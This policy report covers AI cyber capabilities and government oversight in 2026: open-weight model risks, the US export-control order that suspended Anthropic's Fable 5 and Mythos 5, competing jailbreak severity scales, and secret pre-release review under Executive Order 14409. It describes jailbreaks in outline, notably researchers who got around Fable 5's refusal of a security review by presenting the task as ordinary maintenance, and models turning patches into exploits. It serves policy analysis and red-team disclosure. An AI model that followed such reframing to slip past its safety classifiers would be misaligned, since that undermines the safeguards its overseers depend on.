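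The table is too pessimistic in one way, because an attacker with an equally capable model still has to find the same flaw. It is too optimistic in another, because attackers who work backwards from a published patch may not need a model as good as the defenders'. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into exploits that ran code. Open-weight models can now do this too. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the source code before users receive them in an update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks let an attacker steal files from a victim who only visited a web page.

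So the hospital's 90-day wait is dangerous however long the lag is. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn also thinks AI can find and fix the flaws in the time left, but that deploying the fixes is the hard part.

### The argument over restricting open weights

The case for restriction is mainly that a company can't undo the release of an open-weight model. If it misjudges the risk, attackers can keep the model for good, whereas it could add safeguards to a closed model the next day. Attackers are interested in open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2.

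In the same article, the security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for nearly frontier-level security work. Defenders have good reasons to want an open-weight model. A hospital, for example, can run one without anyone's approval and without sending patient data or details of its security weaknesses to another company. The developer cannot change or withdraw the model later. Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models.

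This matters most to people whom the access programmes reject or whose governments fall out with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge for countries that might lose access to American models, as many did for a time in June. Gomes adds that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push users towards channels that nobody can monitor, and would hurt countries that can't train their own models. His evidence is mostly about chip smuggling and employees using banned AI tools, so it is little help in judging whether attackers would be worse off. The open-weight models that poorer countries can run on ordinary servers are much smaller than K3.1 Pro.

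People also disagree about how much harm open weights have done so far. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, and he saw little public sign of damage more than a month after its release. After October's wave of critical flaws, he largely stood by this view in Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

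His evidence matters because some people had predicted disaster. But GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent months using better models to fix software. A leak in April would have given attackers the same abilities before Mozilla had fixed those 423 bugs. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3 may therefore show that the head start worked, and they are weak evidence of what would have happened without it.

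Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the United States considered banning open-weight models in the summer and decided against it. A ban would have stopped American companies from publishing weights, but the strongest open-weight models come from China. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was about three months behind K3.1 Pro. Testing models before release, as the British and American institutes did with K3, looks more useful. It can't stop a Chinese company from publishing, but defenders can use the results to estimate roughly how long they have.

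### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has more say over those releases. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

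The exemption makes sense, because no licence can bring back weights that people have already downloaded. New models still need a licence under the simplified process, so Beijing could presumably delay or refuse a release it considered too dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski had warned that China might restrict its companies' future models, for instance after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. Such restrictions would give defenders everywhere more time to install patches, but would also deny future models to the countries that rely on Chinese open weights as insurance against Washington.

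## The June 2026 US export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States used export law against an American company's models four months before China drafted its controls. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

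### From release to shutdown and back

On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central demand, a licence for release "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Both models were offline by midnight, but Anthropic's other models stayed available.

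On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the letter also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. It did not cover Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a set of American organisations had access again by the end of June, but the company was still working with the government to restore it for other partners at home and abroad.

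### A private letter and a "deemed" export

Commerce normally controls exports through public lists of goods, software and technology, but it can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter saying that a particular transaction needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce fairly regularly sends such letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, covering every foreigner in the world.

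The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Giving a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office access to the models therefore counted as an export to Canada.

To obey the letter and keep its American customers, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of every user. A billing address or network address shows roughly where somebody is, but a French citizen can live in Ohio. A company's account may also serve thousands of employees with whom Anthropic has no direct dealings. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so it could be sure of excluding foreigners only by excluding everyone.

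Companies could prepare for the next such order by collecting proof of nationality in advance. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, the resulting store of identity documents would attract hackers.

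### Is using a model an export?

Commerce claimed two legal grounds for the order, according to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

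Export-control law was written for items that are transferred, but users of a hosted model receive only its answers, not a copy of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown points out that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

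The government could reply that the models' answers are themselves the export, since they reach the user. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog finds that this argument doesn't fit the letter, which named the two models but didn't specify any controlled item among their outputs. BIS has also said that potential access to something is not a release of it.

The letter's legal grounds raise further problems. Earlier rules covered a model's weights, but this letter covered the model itself. It also did not identify any controlled product that the model was needed to make or use. Mayer Brown accepts that a model this good at hacking could interest foreign military intelligence, but a regulation about countries such as China and Russia is an odd basis for denying a Canadian access.

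Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was lawful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls within weeks, so the courts may never settle the question.

There was little other check on the decision. Members of the House of Representatives wrote to Commerce on 18 June, asking for the order's legal basis and whether the department had consulted other departments as required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). If he is right, a single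 department can take a product away from hundreds of millions of people without consulting anyone else in government.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could take a more orderly approach by identifying the technical features that concern it and then publishing a control on any model that has them. Developers would then know the rule before releasing a model, and it would also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

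### The earlier attempt to control hacking tools

Governments had tried to control exports of hacking technology before. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its lists. The wording was so broad that it also covered the work of people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, served on the American expert group that spent years renegotiating the text and won exemptions for defensive work. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the June order repeated the mistake.

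The comparison is fair as far as the drafting goes. Both measures restricted a capability regardless of how people used it, and both exempted some defenders only afterwards. But the Wassenaar text was public, so specialists could point to the faulty words and propose better ones. Nobody outside Anthropic and the government could do that with Lutnick's letter in the days when it mattered most.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects more broadly that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers. This is less convincing for a hosted model, because Anthropic's servers are a chokepoint and the company shut off access within hours. The objection applies much better to open-weight models like Kimi K2.7, which people had already downloaded and which turned out to be capable of the work that had alarmed the US government.

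### What Fable 5 was built to refuse

Whether that work was dangerous depends on what Fable 5's safeguards were for. In a note published when the model returned, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, which its classifiers treat differently.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
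| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration tests, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better tell who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

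A classifier can't perfectly separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. A request to explain why a program crashes may come from the program's author or from someone who hopes to exploit the crash. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this range of requests the safety margin. A wider margin blocks more dangerous requests, but also more requests from people who only want help with their code. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model. In the month before the launch, Anthropic also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

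Because of the margin, someone can get past the classifiers without getting anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes three degrees of jailbreak:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked, but only from the safety margin or just beyond it.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one specific kind of dangerous output, such as an exploit for a certain type of flaw.
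- A universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of dangerous tasks.

Anthropic puts every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in the first group. It had been less definite on 12 June, when it called Amazon's finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

Anthropic also said that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer work by agents within days. CNAS doesn't specify how many kinds of task the jailbreak worked on. Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably couldn't make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

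### What Amazon's researchers found

The Amazon team tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws the researchers had planted. Moussouris, who read the report after Anthropic sent it to her, writes that the model refused to do a security review. The researchers then obtained similar information by presenting the task as ordinary maintenance, and took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test a repair. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

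Moussouris thinks this should never have led to an export control. She argues that a defender has to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and that nobody can remove that ability from a model without making it worse at all three. Anthropic had asked for her opinion, which is a reason for some caution, but she also sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a much more serious claim by officials, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. That would have been a universal jailbreak, or close to one. The government has not published evidence for it, and nothing in Moussouris's account supports it. But she read only one report, and the other companies may have found more.

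Anthropic's best evidence came from giving the same tasks to weaker models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If this is right, the results in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere.

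However, all of the tests used the flaws from the report, some public and others planted. They cannot show what the same technique would have extracted from Fable 5 on a difficult flaw that nobody had found. This matters because Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's skill behind its safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, argued in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could hand Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, but that was true only as long as the safeguards held. The government would have learned more from a test of the technique on hard, unpublished flaws, with Mythos 5 as a comparison, than from another list of models that could solve the easy ones.

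### Ninety minutes on a Friday

The government objected to Anthropic's behaviour as much as to the bypass. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been reckless and had not taken seriously requests to fix the problem. Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the executive order on AI security that President Trump signed on 2 June. In their view, the company could have avoided export controls by engaging more.

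A source close to Anthropic gave Fox Business a different account. The source said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether chief executive Dario Amodei was away at a wellness retreat. These accounts come from unnamed people with an interest in the outcome, so we can't learn much from them about who was at fault. But 90 minutes is very little time to assess a technical claim without details, and Anthropic could presumably have won trust more easily by taking the model down for a weekend than by arguing.

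Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* offers a better defence of the order than the officials did. If a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and judge the technical merits later, because a government can reverse a shutdown but can't take back an exploit that an attacker has already obtained. On the Friday evening, Commerce had a report from a source that the administration, as quoted by CNAS, called a "highly credible trusted partner", and it could not yet know how far the technique went.

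This justifies a pause of several days much better than one of nearly three weeks. It also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model already did most of what Fable 5's safeguards blocked, and only vetted defenders had it, so a way around those safeguards was no new reason to take Mythos 5 from them. Perhaps officials had decided that no foreigner should have such a model, but in that case Amazon's report was irrelevant.

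Others suspected that the order was politically motivated. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's hostility towards the company and its willingness to loosen other export controls. The suspicion is understandable, but the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 in the same month as the order, which suggests its worry about cyber-capable models was real.

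### The open letter and the price of the fix

Stamos organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, calling for the order to be lifted. It appeared on Sunday 14 June. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by that Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). According to SC Media, they argued that the bypass had only enabled secure code review, that other models could do the same, and that the policy would not bind attackers. Stamos feared a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research", which could discourage companies from building such tools.

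The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That assessment helped Anthropic in June, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. If the signatories are right, there is less reason to restrict Mythos 5.

Anthropic settled the dispute by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. With the new classifier, Fable 5 also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more. The open letter had already described the model's strict safeguards as a source of jokes among security people on launch day.

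If Anthropic's own evidence is right, the new classifier seems to have achieved little. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws, so the user gets much the same help unless Opus also refuses. The classifier makes more sense if the technique could have done more than the report showed, or if its main purpose was to let both sides end the dispute. In July, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders", since bugs remain in the software whether or not a model is allowed to look for them.

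### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one before. A finding gets a score on each of four axes, and the total determines its level. Reviewers can then raise the level, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a severe new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

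The table shows scores for Amazon's finding on the four axes. The scores are illustrative and based on the public accounts. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a rating.

| Axis | What it asks | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Zero, if weaker models give the same results |
| Breadth | For how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | Low to medium: several flaws, but one type of work |
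| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns it into an attack? | Low: people did several steps by hand |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn it? | Zero while the report stayed confidential, high once the press had described it |

Under the draft, scoring stops at the first row if a jailbreak provides no capability gain, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however broad or well known it is. An official who believed that the technique could reach Mythos-level skills would score the first row higher, and the other three rows would then count too. The scale therefore leaves the June dispute unresolved but narrows it to whether the technique can reach those skills, which testers can determine.

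Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used logging program, to show why the first axis matters. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then would have given attackers something very valuable, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every security scanner already detects it. As with companies' "uplift" thresholds, the drawback is that the same jailbreak scores lower as other models improve, although it can do just as much damage.

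CNAS published a rival scale on 26 June. It scores universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion. Depth, the useful addition, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a conversation or a long task by an agent. An agent working for hours can do much more harm than a single answer. CNAS also proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. In June, this would have let someone other than the company whose product was offline answer the main question, whether other models could do the same. Neither scale sets the level at which a government should cut off a model, which is what Anthropic most needed to know in June.

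As of early December 2026, no government or other developer appears to have adopted Anthropic's scale, which the company still describes on its own page as an early draft. Anthropic did open a channel for anyone to report jailbreaks, but it covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and pays nothing. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel because researchers need not sign a confidentiality agreement and may warn other affected companies. Most other laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes altogether.

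### Defenders in other countries

For people outside the United States, how quickly access could disappear mattered more than the details of the bypass. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss left allies uncertain and weakened their cyber capabilities. Good relations with Washington did not protect British users, who lost Fable 5 along with everyone else even though AISI had helped test its safeguards before the launch.

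The 26 June approval let American organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. But Glasswing members abroad, who reportedly included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had to wait.

The order probably did little immediate damage. Mythos 5 had been out for three days, older models still worked, and most break-ins rely on basic failings that can be fixed without a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say the exposure lies in the future. It will grow if a power company starts to depend on such a model to check every update, because a similar order could then stop the checks overnight.

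They propose that governments negotiate guarantees of access. A contract with Anthropic can't provide this, because the company has to obey American law whatever it has promised a customer. The US government would have to give the guarantee, and it would almost certainly keep an exception for national security. The June order was a national security measure, so a guarantee of permanent access would offer little protection in the situation it is meant for.

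More limited promises seem realistic. Washington could exempt named defenders in allied countries in advance, much as it exempted American ones on 26 June, so that a dispute over the public model would not affect them. It could also promise a few days' notice before cutting off access, unless there is evidence of an ongoing attack. A Dutch grid operator could use that time to finish a scan and move its work to another model. The United States would give up little by making both promises, because these users have already been vetted and exempting them would not restore public access to the model.

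Smaller countries have little to offer in return on their own. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers are stronger together, and a joint request from Europe, Canada and Japan would carry more weight than one from the Netherlands alone. Woodward and Rogoyski also want regions to pool their resources. Training a rival to Mythos this way looks unpromising because the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A shared data centre that runs open-weight models for hospitals and utilities would be much cheaper, and it would keep working if the US issued another such order.

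## Executive Order 14409 and government review before release

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 3 sets up a voluntary procedure for developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. Later that month, the White House used an improvised version of this procedure on OpenAI. In August it finished the detailed rules and decided not to publish them.

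### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary programme.

The order required agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at hacking, and to set a capability threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models reach the threshold and become "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

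Under the voluntary programme, a developer can do the following:

- Ask the government whether a model it is still building would count as a covered frontier model.
- Give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it.
- Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, though press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' head start. A developer that used all 30 days in January might give the model to browser makers and power companies in February and to the public in April.

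Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only that section, so the government keeps its powers under other laws. Commerce claimed two of those powers when it wrote to Anthropic. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so a developer couldn't rely on it in court if officials kept a model for 40 days.

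Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that developers can decline the program but not the designation, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The order attaches no duties to the designation, but a company might lose or gain customers because of it. The company may also find it hard to contest a classified test.

### Why 90 days became 30

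An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, and told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense.

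He is right only if the government can do its review during the company's own final checks. In that case, 30 days is a small burden on the company and probably enough for testing. It is much less useful for repairing software, since a hard repair like PHP's took 71 days. Ninety days would have been enough for that repair, but every defender outside the programme would have waited longer for the model.

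### GPT-5.6 and its twenty approved customers

OpenAI went through a review of this kind before the agencies had written the rules. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked it to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

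OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for about a month and knew it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI shared company names with the government, which gave feedback on them. They also report critics' concern that a company left off such a list has no published criteria to check and nobody to appeal to.

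GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models in the release, was below the Critical threshold in OpenAI's own policy. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. However, OpenAI also reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, so officials had some reason to be cautious about a model with similar results.

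OpenAI wrote that this sort of government process should not become "the long-term default", but it accepted the limits as the best way to reach a general release within weeks. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration approved the release on 8 July and OpenAI released the model to everyone the next day. The restricted preview had lasted 13 days.

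The thirteen days gave OpenAI's testers more time to look for jailbreaks and officials more time to examine the model. Defenders had very little time to repair anything, and only about 20 companies had access at the start. OpenAI's announcement also didn't name any test that the model had to pass before general release, so outsiders can't tell whether the model was released because it passed a test or because officials had no further objections.

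### CAISI's agreements and the NSA's role

The Commerce Department had a testing programme before the order. On 5 May, its AI centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

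Under the agreements, CAISI can test the five developers' models before and after release. The developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so testers can measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models not yet released. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that staff from other agencies can take part and that the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

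CAISI was supposed to be the industry's main contact in government. But Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reports that spy agencies and Commerce disagreed over who should test models. The June order settled much of the dispute in the NSA's favour. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, while Commerce, acting through NIST, is only one of the offices the agencies must consult. The order leaves CAISI's agreements in place but doesn't explain how the two reviews fit together. The NSA could use CAISI's results, or a company's model could be tested twice.

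The two agencies have different strengths. The NSA knows how real attackers break into well-defended networks, a skill that public tests measure poorly. CAISI has worked openly with companies and researchers. In a letter published in June, Senator Ted Budd addressed press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He asked for the two agencies to work together and for CAISI to publish what it could (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Any such ban was incomplete, because CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July. But K3 is a Chinese model, and a hospital choosing between American models would also benefit from published results on those.

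The NSA also wants to use the models it assesses. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the agency has been experimenting with a version of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A separate directive in June required defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

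A developer could reasonably ask whether a model it hands over for review might be used for spying, even if the NSA's measurements are accurate. The order requires suitable terms on use, confidentiality and intellectual property, but the White House has kept those terms private, along with other details.

Government agencies don't always act together. When the Commerce Department cut off access to Mythos 5 in June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access too.

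### The August framework

An official said in early August that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) has the fullest account.

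| | June order | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for hacking skill | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Who is in charge | The NSA's director designates covered models | Officials from several offices carry out the review |
| Version to submit | Covers models still under development | As close to the public release as possible |
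| Security of the model | Protections to be worked out | High-security storage and detailed access logs |

The framework reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Such a risk could include much more than hacking, the only ability the order's benchmark measures.

Axios also reports that employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review, but doesn't specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, thinks they are the developer's staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which many earlier proposals ignored. But if companies submit models that are nearly ready for release, their staff may already have been using those models for months before the restriction begins.

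It is also unclear how much anyone has used the framework. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, but that was before the framework was finished. In late August, Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

### Secret tests and secret procedures

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the framework is still changing.

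There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers could train their models on a published test, and Astra's results on ExploitBench have shown how memory of old flaws can distort a score. Some tasks may involve unpatched flaws. A list of attacks the NSA considers difficult could also help foreign governments work out what the agency can do itself.

None of this requires the procedure to be secret. A company could know whom to contact, how long the review lasts and how to challenge a decision without seeing the test questions. Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The argument that the framework is still changing is also weak, because agencies often publish drafts.

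Secrecy is hardest on companies that weren't at the meeting. OpenAI can plan its next release around rules it has read, while a small developer of security models doesn't know whether to allow for a month's delay. The order lets the developer ask whether its model qualifies, but it may have to spend most of its budget on the model before it gets an answer. Forlini reports that some smaller companies attended, though Nolan's source says only a handful of companies were there. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

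Open-source developers also object to the exclusion of open-weight models. It spares them a review, but they fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. I find the fear about customers plausible for banks and hospitals, which often have to justify what they buy, but less so for a programmer choosing a free model. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, was at the meeting, so the problem depends partly on the developer's size.

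Several people have tried to obtain the framework's text through freedom-of-information law. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested it on 7 August in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). In a court filing dated 1 September, Protect Democracy (2026) said that neither the Treasury nor Commerce's export-control bureau had acknowledged the request. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

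### Foreign and open-weight models

The order doesn't limit the programme to American companies. As written, it allows a French or Chinese developer to submit a model and the NSA to designate a foreign one. In practice, the programme hardly reaches the foreign models that concern Washington most. It depends on developers wanting to cooperate with the US government, and the framework excludes open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and the models that followed it. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them.

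Developers in friendly countries may also hesitate. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that handing a model to an American spy agency for classified tests could raise concerns about national security and control of data in the developer's home country. It is also unclear whether allied governments can become trusted partners. When Axios asked about this for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the European Union declined to comment and the British government didn't reply.

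U.S. officials have also considered putting Chinese AI developers on a trade blacklist called the Entity List, making American companies that host their models liable for any resulting breaches, and advising people not to use the models. These measures could reduce the use of Chinese models in the United States, but they wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from downloading one.

The exclusion of open-weight models also has a political explanation. On the day companies learned of the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the whole planet to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). A review could slow that adoption. But review before release would be most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall weights after they are downloaded. Officials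 told companies that they might add open-weight models later.

### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on AI, a broader voluntary agreement with President Trump. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among them.

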